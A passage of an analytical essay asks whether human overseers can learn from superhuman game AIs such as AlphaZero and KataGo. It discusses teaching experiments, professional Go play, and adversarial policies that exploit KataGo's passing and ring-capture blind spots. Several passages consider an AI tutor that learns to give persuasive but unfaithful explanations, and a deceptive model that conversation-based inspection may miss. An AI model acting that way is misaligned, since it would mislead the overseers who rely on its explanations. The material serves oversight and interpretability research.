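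They describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. The label wouldn't help a player much, since most positions allow many regrouping moves and few of them are good. Even the names of familiar concepts barely helped the stronger language model in Cui and colleagues' test.

Schut and colleagues also tried to describe the new concepts by their relations to human ones, which Schut compares to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". They used regressions to find which concepts tend to appear in the same positions, and drew a link wherever the relation was statistically significant. This produced 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, an average of over 200 leading out of each concept. In two examples, a network trained on one concept did better on linked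 concepts than on unlinked ones, so the links carry some information. But a concept with that many links is still hard to define through them, and the grandmasters learned from examples alone.

### Four grandmasters

All four participants held or had previously held a world championship title. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was rated between 2600 and 2700. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

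In the first phase, the players looked for the best move in each puzzle, which gave a baseline. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player therefore solved between 24 and 32 different puzzles. (The reported totals of 36 to 48 seem to count the first set twice.)

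| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. (The paper gives the last player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 of 16.) The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a position as "very complicated". A player said that one plan, which involved advancing a pawn in front of White's own king, was "not natural".

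In another puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats to e3. Schut and colleagues find the novelty in a later variation, where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, and White would be lost if the pawn were not there. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster agreed that the move to g5 was clever, but for other reasons. The pawn on h6 spoils Black's plan of advancing another pawn to f5, and it gives White's pawns something to attack. Both reasons are familiar, so the grandmaster may have appreciated the move without learning the idea that the researchers thought was new.

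On this concept, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut concludes that the player didn't learn another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. The player had found AlphaZero's pawn advance in one of the early puzzles, but in a later puzzle they rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero had considered the same reply and evaluated the rook as badly placed.

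### What could explain the higher scores

With so few players, part of the improvement could be luck. If the lesson made no difference and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would do better one time in 16. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But 13 whole-number changes with that breakdown and average must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be significant at the usual 5 percent level if the standard error were 0.32, but it might not be if the changes were more spread out. Schut and colleagues say the result should count only as a proof of concept.

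Practice is harder to rule out than luck as an explanation for the players' higher scores. In the first phase, the players didn't know what kind of answer the researchers wanted. By the third, they had seen 12 to 16 solutions, many of them quiet and unnatural-looking moves. A player who had learned only to distrust the obvious move might have scored higher on any set of AlphaZero puzzles. The experiment with networks controlled for this by training some of the pupil networks on random positions, but the experiment with people had no such control group. Schut acknowledges in the thesis that the players also took no test on a concept they hadn't been taught.

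The paper gives two replies. The first is that elite players already search for non-obvious ideas and work constantly with engines, so a dozen more examples should not change their habits much. This is plausible, but one player's improvement from 0 to 5 correct answers is also what one would expect from someone who began by giving practical human moves and then realized what counted as correct. The second reply is that learning to look for the patterns an engine would consider is itself valuable, because engines are superhuman. That is true if the aim is better chess, but it doesn't support the claim that the players learned 13 particular concepts, or even eight.

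Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct could bias the scores either way. Players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned. The scores may also overstate it, because a player can find the first move without seeing AlphaZero's plan. The grandmaster who found the early pawn advance admitted missing a queen move that mattered later in the plan. A different move could also be a reasonable choice for a person. Schut notes that people who are ahead often simplify to reduce the risk of a mistake, while AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer a simple or quick win. A grandmaster might reject the queen move to c1 because they don't trust themselves to play the next 20 moves as well as AlphaZero would.

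The study also can't show how many machine-only concepts people could learn. If some of AlphaZero's play can't be taught in any short lesson, as in the incompressibility argument, the first filter would probably have removed it before a grandmaster saw it. The search covered two layers, less than a tenth of the network, and only concepts that a single direction can represent. A person may also be unable to learn a concept that helps an early copy of AlphaZero. The study is decent evidence that experts can quickly learn something from some of these concepts. Nobody tried to teach the discarded candidates to people, so we don't know whether people could learn them.

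### Learning to find a move and learning to reject one

The AI researcher Collin Burns has argued that unsupervised methods of finding concepts should scale to superhuman systems. If they do, they would offer an empirical approach to ELK that aims to work in typical cases, without the worst-case guarantee that Christiano and colleagues sought. Burns and others had already contrasted pairs of inputs to find directions in a language model's activations that correlate with whether a statement is true. Schut and colleagues similarly contrast pairs of continuations.

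The search for AlphaZero's concepts uses no human labels, so labelling mistakes can't affect it. This is an advantage for ELK, because mistakes in human labels favour the human simulator.

But the method uses AlphaZero's preferences in place of labels. The continuation AlphaZero favours has to score higher on the concept, whether or not it is better. If AlphaZero has misjudged a position, the method will look for a vector that fits the misjudgement, and a person who learns from the resulting puzzles will learn to make the same mistake. An overseer also can't use the vector to answer questions such as whether White's attack is sound. It indicates only that two continuations differ in some way that correlates with AlphaZero's preference, and people still have to work out what the difference means.

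The grandmasters practised finding AlphaZero's moves. An overseer has to decide whether to accept a recommendation, including when it is wrong, and getting better at one task may not improve performance on the other. Suppose a system makes 100 surprising recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad. Before a lesson, an overseer approves 45 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. The lesson includes only surprising recommendations that turned out well, and afterwards the overseer approves 72 of the good ones and 6 of the bad ones. Correct judgements rise from 53 to 76, but the overseer also approves three times as many bad recommendations. If the harm from a bad recommendation is much greater than the benefit from a good one, the lesson has made oversight worse.

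Schut and colleagues could have run a test closer to oversight, because they had thousands of positions in which the stronger version of AlphaZero disagreed with the weaker one. They could have shown players both moves, unlabelled, and asked which was better, before and after the lesson. Players who had only learned to like strange moves would not improve on positions where the weaker version's move was the stranger one. Even this would test only whether people can catch a weaker program's mistakes when a stronger one supplies the answers, and overseers of the strongest system available have no stronger one to supply them.

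### Michie's criterion

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging learning programs by what they teach people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his three levels. A weak learner gets better at its task as it sees more data. A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in a symbolic form that people can interpret. An ultra-strong learner makes people better at the task than they would have become by studying the same data alone. AlphaZero by itself is a weak learner in this sense, despite its strength at chess.

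Ai and colleagues express the criterion as a difference between two groups of people:

$$E_{ex}=\tau_{ex}\big(D,H_2,M(E)\big)-\tau_h\big(D,H_1,E\big)$$

$D$ is the task, and $E$ is a set of examples with their correct answers. Group $H_1$ studies the examples, and group $H_2$ studies $M(E)$, the explanation that machine $M$ produces from them. Each $\tau$ is a group's average score on new cases. The machine can be ultra-strong only if $E_{ex}$ is reliably above zero.

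The grandmaster study doesn't measure this quantity, because it compares the same people before and after a lesson. The lesson was also close to what $H_1$ receives, which is positions with AlphaZero's answers. The machine added only the choice of positions and the lines of play. To test whether those additions helped, the study would have needed a second group that studied AlphaZero positions chosen without the concept vectors.

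Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first experiment to meet the criterion in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns short programs made of logical rules. These programs, which people could read directly, served as the explanations for a task about relations between objects. Later experiments turned such programs into words and pictures, which helped people learn a winning strategy for a simple game and rediscover merge sort, a standard method of sorting a list. According to Ai and colleagues, explanations in these studies did harm when following them took more effort than solving the problem unaided.

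This is a serious limit for anyone hoping to learn from AlphaZero. The explanations that worked were short because the programs they described were short. Experts had written the templates that turned those programs into English, but an AlphaZero network has no such program to translate.

Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could at least replace the experts. The task was to find the faulty part of an electrical circuit in as few tests as possible. A good strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. A logic-programming system learned this strategy, several language models turned it into explanations, and language models given other prompts graded them. After checking the best-rated explanations for errors, the researchers gave them to 62 people. Another 42 people received short explanations written by experts, and 40 studied without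 any. All three groups then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, which all call for the same strategy.

The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first question, the expert explanations helped with circuits by about one standard deviation compared with studying alone, and the language models' explanations didn't help. The benefit of the expert explanations is uncertain because the researchers had not planned this comparison and a single question is a crude measure of ability. The language models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well write better explanations.

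Another finding, which seems likelier to last, is that the language models used as graders preferred the pipeline's explanations to the experts' templates from the earlier studies, which had helped people learn. Ai and colleagues think the grading rewarded detail and ignored how much work it made for the reader. If developers use AI systems to select explanations for overseers, they will need to test whether the explanations improve overseers' judgements, because neither a high grade from another model nor a reader's impression of having understood is enough to show that.

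Many people also already know the circuit strategy of halving the possibilities, for example from guessing games. If explaining such a simple idea doesn't help people, the problem is probably the explanation. A failure to teach one of AlphaZero's concepts would be harder to interpret, because the concept itself could also be too difficult.

### Teaching in conversation

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero questions. When they chose a different move from AlphaZero's, they saw the continuations it had calculated, but these might not include a refutation of their own idea. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players make their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. This requires no language, and in chess it gives players evidence that doesn't depend on trusting an explanation. For example, a player can test whether the rook capture on h5 throws away White's advantage by trying it and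 seeing how Black replies.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes going further with agentic interpretability, in which a language model helps a person understand it over the course of a conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, offers clarifications without being asked, and adapts as the person learns. The person builds a picture of how the model works. Kim and colleagues contrast this with inspective interpretability, such as probing and patching, in which the model is only an object of study.

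One hypothetical example is a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then introduce a new concept through puzzles designed for that player. The approach draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. Such a tutor would address two weaknesses of the grandmaster study, which did not tailor its examples to each player and gave players a fixed amount of time.

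Nobody has tested the tutor on grandmasters, and its explanations may be persuasive without describing what led to the move. AlphaZero avoided this problem because it gave no explanations, only continuations that came directly from the search that chose the move. A good teacher has a detailed model of the pupil, which is also what a human simulator needs. A tutor rewarded when players report that they understand could learn to give whichever explanation each player finds most convincing.

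Kim and colleagues concede that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that methods that inspect a model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. They argue that people should learn from current models soon, while they are mostly cooperative. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while changing its activations, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. If the model's explanation is that a certain feature drove its choice, but removing that feature changes nothing, researchers have reason to doubt the explanation. The attempts to trace moves through Leela's networks suggest that this check would be incomplete.

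Evaluation is also difficult because each conversation depends on what the person says, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or isolate the cause of an improvement. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to play the part of the human in some tests. But Ai and colleagues found that models' judgements of an explanation did not predict what people learned from it, which is a reason for caution.

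People also need a way to refer to a machine-only concept when they discuss it. Ordinary words carry existing meanings, so calling the queen move to c1 a manoeuvre makes it sound more familiar than it is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. As Kim and colleagues describe the method, a new word usually means something slightly different from the nearest human word. For example, one word might mean a good answer by the model's standards rather than by people's. A person could then ask the model for answers that are good by its standards, compare them with answers that people prefer, and discuss the difference. In the chess example, the tutor's new concept has such a name, "super_chess_37".

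A new word avoids the false impression that the person already knows the concept, but they still have to learn its meaning from examples and from how the model uses it. Someone could discuss super_chess_37 fluently and still be unable to recognize it. To test whether a person has learned the word, researchers could check whether they can apply it to new positions, much as in the grandmasters' study, and whether they notice when the tutor applies it to the wrong position, which that study didn't test.

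## Field evidence: what professional players have learned from engines

Professional Go players have had much more time to learn from superhuman programs than the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study, who saw a few dozen positions. Anyone has been able to download a superhuman Go program since 2017, and the best players now study with one for hours every day. These programs don't explain their moves in words, but they will evaluate any position on request and have no incentive to mislead. What professionals have learned from them is therefore some guide to what overseers could learn from a stronger system that isn't trying to deceive them.

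### Move quality after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.86 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations and chose its own best move. The quality of the human move is then

$$\text{DQI}=100-\big(Q(s,a_{\text{AI}})-Q(s,a_{\text{human}})\big)$$

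where $Q(s,a)$ is KataGo's estimate, in percent, of the chance of winning after move $a$ in position $s$. If KataGo gives its own move a 52 percent chance and the player's move 49 percent, the player's move scores 97. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had suggested that players learn from AI mainly in that part.

The average quality of professional Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years. It rose soon after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. The estimates adjust for who was playing, so a stronger generation replacing a weaker one can't fully explain the rise.

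To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. The game's novelty score was 60 minus that move's number, so a game that first became novel at move 10 scored 50. These scores also jumped after 2016, as players departed from known sequences earlier. The researchers then used a regression to compare the quality of the novel moves with that of all other moves, before and after AI. The table gives the estimates in percentage points of winning chance, relative to a non-novel move before AI.

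| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.60 |
| The game's first novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves used to be clearly worse than ordinary ones and are now almost as good. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved play partly by encouraging players to try new things. But under their definition, each game has only one novel move. If the other 59 moves improved by 0.60 points each and the novel one by 1.11, novel moves account for about 3 percent of the total improvement. Novelty may still matter indirectly, since every later move follows from the novel one, but the regression doesn't test that.

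The study has no comparison group, because all professionals got strong programs at about the same time. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why a curve that had been flat since 1950 would turn upward just then. Using KataGo as the standard is a more awkward problem, because professionals study with it and similar programs. They may also pick up its mistakes, which the index would count as improvements.

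### Copied patterns or better judgement

Players could have raised their scores by memorizing what the programs play, so Shin and colleagues looked for signs of this. When they excluded the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the quality of the rest still rose. By move 21, 99 percent of games had departed from every earlier game in the database, yet quality also improved between moves 21 and 50. Quality improved as well in replies to opponents who had just deviated from KataGo's choice. The rise in novelty barely changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the historical record, dated just before AlphaGo, so that moves copied from such games would no longer count as new.

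tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, argues that none of these tests works for Go. The author is a competitive Go player who rereads the published results and adds no new statistics. Chess players memorize whole positions, but Go players memorize joseki, the standard local sequences, and early in the game the corners hardly affect one another. In one of the author's own practice games, the whole board was new to a database of 80,000 games from move 7. At move 36, neither player had yet made a move that they hadn't memorized in its local setting.

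A simple calculation strengthens this objection. Suppose professionals know 50 sequences, and each of the four corners contains one of them. That allows $50^4$, or 6.25 million, different boards, more than 60 times the number of games in the study. Almost every game would be "novel" even though no player had needed to invent anything. The 600,000 added moves amount to about 10,000 games of 60 moves, so they would contain very few of these combinations.

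The tests that rely on KataGo's first choice have a similar weakness. According to tuesdaybornwhale, an early position often has more than ten moves that are about equally good, and professionals know most of them. A player who deviates from the first choice may be playing a different memorized move, and the opponent may have memorized the reply.

The blogger's main evidence is that, in the earlier study from 2021, the quality of play improved only up to about move 60 of a game that lasts around 240 moves. In a typical tournament game, the blogger makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and they matter less than the later ones. On this reading, players have copied patterns from AI without understanding them well enough to play better afterwards.

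The undisputed gain is 0.60 percentage points of winning chance per move. tuesdaybornwhale reports that a one-point mistake early in an even game lowers a player's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points. At that rate, the gain equals 0.03 to 0.06 points on the board per move, or roughly one or two points over the 30 moves that each player makes in the opening. That can decide a game between professionals, but it is a small change after 66 years of stagnation and several years of access to a superhuman program.

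I would not infer much from the flat curve after move 60, though. The blogger acknowledges that the index measures late mistakes poorly, because a mistake barely changes the chance of winning once one side is far ahead. Better openings might also leave games closer at move 60, and the same mistake changes the chance of winning more in a close game. Unchanged skill would then look like a decline, and a flat curve could hide some improvement. Researchers could test this more fairly by using KataGo's score estimates to count the points that players lose after move 60 in the same games.

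Using a memorized pattern well takes some judgement too. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who thinks the main lesson of AI openings was that players can break off any pattern early if the rest of the board warrants it. Morse has the impression that professionals now rely more on principles and less on long sequences, though he admits he does not know in detail how the very best players study.

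The data show that professionals open games better than they used to, but not that they judge unfamiliar positions better. An overseer needs judgement mostly for unfamiliar cases, because in a familiar one it may be enough to remember what the system recommended last time and how that turned out.

### AlphaZero's influence on chess

Chess is a different kind of test, because players had been using superhuman engines for about a decade when AlphaZero appeared in 2017. AlphaZero mainly offered them a new style of play. DeepMind never released the program, so players had to learn from its published games and later from Leela.

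Professional chess players seem to have learned from engines. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on making AlphaZero's chess more varied, cites work by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta (2022) as evidence that AlphaZero influenced how professionals play. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero an inspiration for his own change as a player, according to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*.

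A change in players' style is weaker evidence of understanding than an improvement in their play would be, since they can copy a plan without knowing when it is sound. But the change suggests that the chess self-play produces isn't completely alien to people, since nobody can adopt a style they can't recognize.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, has probably learned more from these programs than anyone else. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that he studies with AI for more than ten hours a day. His moves match the AI's recommendation 37.5 percent of the time, against an average of 28.5 percent for professionals. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo in Seoul.

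Shin Jin-seo received a handicap of two stones, placed before KataGo's first move. KataGo also got only half a point of compensation for not moving first, when 7.5 would be fair. Morse values the combined advantage at about 18 points. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and could not compute while Shin was thinking. Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group of stones.

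Before the match he had never beaten a program with two stones in training, only with three. On move 3 of the first game, KataGo approached a corner in a very unusual way. He said afterwards that this move had undone all his preparation and that he had even felt like asking to start again. According to the same newspaper, he made no outright mistakes in the opening, but his lead shrank. A small slip at move 90 forced him to attack a white group in the centre. The attack failed, and he eventually resigned.

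It isn't clear that move 3 was good. KataGo has a mode for handicap games in which it plays as if its opponent looks ahead less than it does, which makes it more aggressive. Morse believes the organizers had turned down some of this mode's features, and that KataGo plays the move so rarely without them that chance is an unlikely explanation. Shin Jin-seo took the move as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of playing its best moves. By Morse's account, Shin then played too defensively, and later too aggressively to make up for it.

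Much of the damage therefore came from what he inferred from the move. A system that does something strange for an unimportant reason could mislead an overseer in the same way. Although the action itself may be harmless, the overseer's theory about it can make later decisions worse.

He won the other two games. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes the second game as the first official win by any professional against KataGo. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports the margin in the third and gives his starting lead as 18.5 points. The last column of the table is that lead minus the final margin.

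| Game | Date | Result for Shin Jin-seo | Points lost from the starting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July 2026 | Lost by resignation | More than 18.5 |
| 2 | 19 July 2026 | Won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July 2026 | Won by 11.5 points | 7 |

Under these conditions, the gap between the best human and KataGo was thus about 7 to 20 points per game. The lower figure is about what White normally gets for moving second, so one could read the third game as nearly even. Morse mentions this reading but doesn't believe it. KataGo plays differently when it starts far behind, and its opponent was protecting a lead, which is easier than building one. Shin Jin-seo himself said that nobody can currently beat AI on even terms, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*.

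Three games is also a very small sample. In casual online games with two stones, professionals beat FineArt, another strong program, about 10 percent of the time. A player with a 10 percent chance of winning each game would win at least two of three less than 3 percent of the time. So the result suggests something was different in Seoul, perhaps his own strength, the long thinking time, or KataGo's settings.

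The way he won is better evidence of what people can learn from engines than the win itself. In the second game he chose the "flying knife", a huge joseki that fills a corner and leaves less of the board to fight over. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes this as a deliberate plan to limit KataGo's chances of catching up. Morse says he played the joseki perfectly because he had memorized KataGo's own answers. tuesdaybornwhale considers this kind of copying superficial, but it helped him a great deal here. He then had to survive a middle-game fight, where memory could not have helped much.

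In the third game Shin Jinseo avoided fights and gave up points on purpose to keep the position simple. After the match he said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to the headline of 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). He used none of the exploits that have let much weaker players beat KataGo. He had learned which kinds of position KataGo handles better than he does, and he steered away from them. This is knowledge of the program more than of Go, and overseers could use similar knowledge of a system whose reasons they can't follow.

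Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated variations at least as well as KataGo in all three games, but judges the resulting positions far less accurately. After working out two lines, Shin may be unable to tell that one leaves him ahead by 9 points and the other by 7. Players have been able to see KataGo's score estimate for any position for years, yet even the best of them still can't make equally good estimates themselves. For ELK, this means that a system can truthfully report what it knows and the overseer can still have no idea how it knows.

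### Endgame tablebases and the human window

A winning move by KataGo might still be a mistake that its opponent failed to punish. Husna (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the program in Go positions that an exact solver can play perfectly, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8 percent of the matches. The correct answer is known for every chess position with few pieces, and these positions offer the clearest examples of unexplained play.

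An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with a given small number of pieces, together with its result under perfect play and how long any win takes. A program builds it backwards from checkmate. It first marks all checkmate positions, then those from which the attacker can move into a marked position and those from which the defender can't avoid doing so. It repeats these steps until it finds no new positions to mark, and the unmarked positions are draws. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

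Some of the wins take hundreds of moves. In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found positions in which a rook and knight beat two knights but need 243 moves to force the first decisive capture. With seven pieces on the board, the longest forced checkmate takes 549 moves. For long stretches nothing seems to happen, and grandmasters can't say what most of the moves are for. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster understood this kind of play no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

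A tablebase uses no neural network and contains no concepts, and anyone can check an entry by looking up the positions one move later. People still can't explain its answers, even though they are certain and the method is completely transparent. Unexplained play is therefore not good evidence of concepts that only machines have. Interpretability tools would not help here because nothing in a tablebase is hidden.

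Michie, who also proposed the criterion for ultra-strong learning, used the term "human window" for the range of methods that a person can both follow and carry out. A method can fall outside this window because it needs too much memory, as a table with an answer for every position does, or too much calculation, as a search through every line to the end of the game does.

The ending of king and rook against king has methods of all these kinds. Not counting mirror images and rotations, there are 28,056 positions with the defender to move, and perfect play wins every winnable position in at most 16 moves. Nobody memorizes the best move for each position. Beginners learn to confine the defending king with the rook, bring up their own king, and shrink the enclosed area until the defending king is trapped at the edge. This often takes longer than perfect play, but it always works and can be explained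 in one sentence.

People can sometimes find such a method for a harder ending by practising against the machine. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a pioneer of tablebases, had his program defend with a rook against grandmaster Walter Browne's queen. The starting position could be won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within the 50 that the rules allowed, because the program's best defences looked unnatural to him. He studied the ending, tried again, and won on the 50th move, though he still had not learned to play it perfectly.

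Nobody has found anything comparable for the 243-move win. The win is about the best available example for the incompressibility argument, but it doesn't prove it. A tablebase normally shows the shortest win, and a longer one might follow a plan that people could understand. To rule this out, someone would have to search for simple winning methods, which is much harder than searching for fast ones.

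Browne and Shin Jin-seo both gave up some quality, Browne in moves and Shin in points, to stay with play they could manage. An overseer could make the same trade by asking a system for its best recommendation inside the human window instead of its best recommendation overall. Games are unusual because an engine can measure how much this loses. In the third game in Seoul, Shin gave up at most 7 points, which he could easily spare. But in a position with only one winning move, choosing a simpler alternative would lose the game.

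### Learning from a program without deferring to it

Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, now says that Shin Jin-seo is so much stronger than him that he would need a handicap to play him, and he attributes this to AI. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports a discussion in which Lee said that understanding about three out of ten AI moves is enough to be a top player. The estimate is offhand, and he didn't define understanding, but if it is even roughly right, professionals still can't explain most of the programs' moves after ten years of intense study, even though their income depends on it. Lee adds that players have begun to develop their own styles again, building them from AI patterns.

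The benefit seems to depend a lot on how people use the program. Morse starts with a theory, for example that a certain exchange of moves should improve the score by half a point. If KataGo's estimate drops by 3 points instead, he tries to work out why and changes the theory. Each prediction can fail, so he finds out whether he has understood something. Before strong programs existed, he would have needed to ask stronger players, most of whom live in Asia.

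People who look at the answer first lose this check. Morse finds that weaker players have become far too sure that a move is right because KataGo recommends it. tuesdaybornwhale describes an acquaintance who reached the top rank on a Go server and credited his improvement to studying with AI, but his games showed that he was cheating in every one. In the blogger's experience, such players believe they are still making the decisions, although they nearly always play the program's first choice. An overseer who reads an AI's recommendations and then approves them could have the same illusion.

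The very best players sometimes disagree with KataGo. In commentaries on his own games, Shin Jin-seo has pointed to moves that KataGo recommends but he considers errors. But strong players can also see errors that aren't there. Morse once studied a game KataGo had played against itself and concluded that the program had overlooked a clever move about 50 moves ahead. The program's records showed that its search had found the move. KataGo had played into the move anyway because that was the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point.

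Nobody seems to have counted how often professionals are right when they overrule KataGo. Researchers could collect such disagreements and settle many of them with a much deeper search. The result would be better evidence about oversight than the quality of professional openings or the score in Seoul, because it would measure whether ten years of study have taught people when not to trust the program.

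## Adversarial experiments: blunders by superhuman agents that people can recognise

Nobody knows how often people are right when they disagree with KataGo. But in one kind of position even a weak amateur would be right, because a person can see a danger on the board that the superhuman agent misses. Researchers discovered this kind of position by training another program solely to beat KataGo.

### Training an adversary

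Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues presented *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. They froze the strongest KataGo network of the time, so that it could not learn from its losses, and trained an adversary against it using a variant of KataGo's own training method. The adversary played against the frozen KataGo instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo. Its tree search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own policy head to predict its opponent's.

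Training the adversary required access to KataGo's outputs for any position but not to its parameters. Anyone who downloads the program gets both. The adversary started from random parameters and would at first have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it trained against early versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Later stages gave KataGo more visits (search simulations) per move.

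The first adversary to succeed exploited a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning the opponent could capture them if play continued, and remove them. The computer rules that KataGo trained under leave most dead stones on the board, and an empty area counts for a player only if no opposing stone borders it. The adversary secured one corner, scattered some dead stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo also passed and lost, because the dead stones kept its empty areas from counting. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games this way against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

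Human players would have scored these games as wins for KataGo, so the pass attack is weak evidence about its understanding of Go. Passing was still a mistake under the rules KataGo had trained on. The team fixed it by forbidding KataGo to pass when a pass could change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played. Repeating the training against this patched version produced a much more interesting attack.

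### The ring

Stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Beginners learn these rules in their first lessons.

The second adversary starts by building a small, safe group in an area that KataGo dominates. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring, which does not have two eyes, and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo mostly plays elsewhere, and its value head typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until a move or two before the adversary captures the entire ring, when it is much too late to save the stones or the game.

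Training this cyclic adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched version with 4,096 visits, which is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost 82 percent of 50 games with a million visits and 72 percent with ten million. More search therefore helps somewhat, but it is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

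Search corrected Leela's errors on most of its "forgotten" puzzles because the value head was usually right. In the ring positions, KataGo's value head is wrong, so the search keeps reaching positions where the ring is doomed and evaluating the ring as safe, unless it happens to look far enough ahead to find the capture. Comparing the policy head with the value head would have caught most of Leela's errors, but it would not reveal KataGo's error to an overseer here.

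### What people did with the attack

The adversary is a poor Go player. According to *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The adversary's search modelled Wang as a version of KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage, though the team doubts it would have won with a better model. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move did not improve its results against KataGo, so its success does not seem to come from looking further ahead.

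Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on the Go server KGS against the strongest program then available there, which was based on KataGo. Pelrine also captured the ring in the remaining game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat the program after giving it a nine-stone handicap, a head start with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone.

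The adversary did less well against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, while its search still predicted the replies KataGo would have made. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero. The sample is tiny and the settings may have differed, but Pelrine, who understood the idea, seems to have adapted it better than the program that found it. Other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

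The cyclic attack is one of the best examples of people learning something a machine discovered, judged by Schut and colleagues' transfer test. Like the grandmasters in their study, Pelrine learned from recorded play, without an explanation from the machine. The attack was probably easier to learn because it uses only ideas that Go players already have, such as liberties, safe groups and races to capture.

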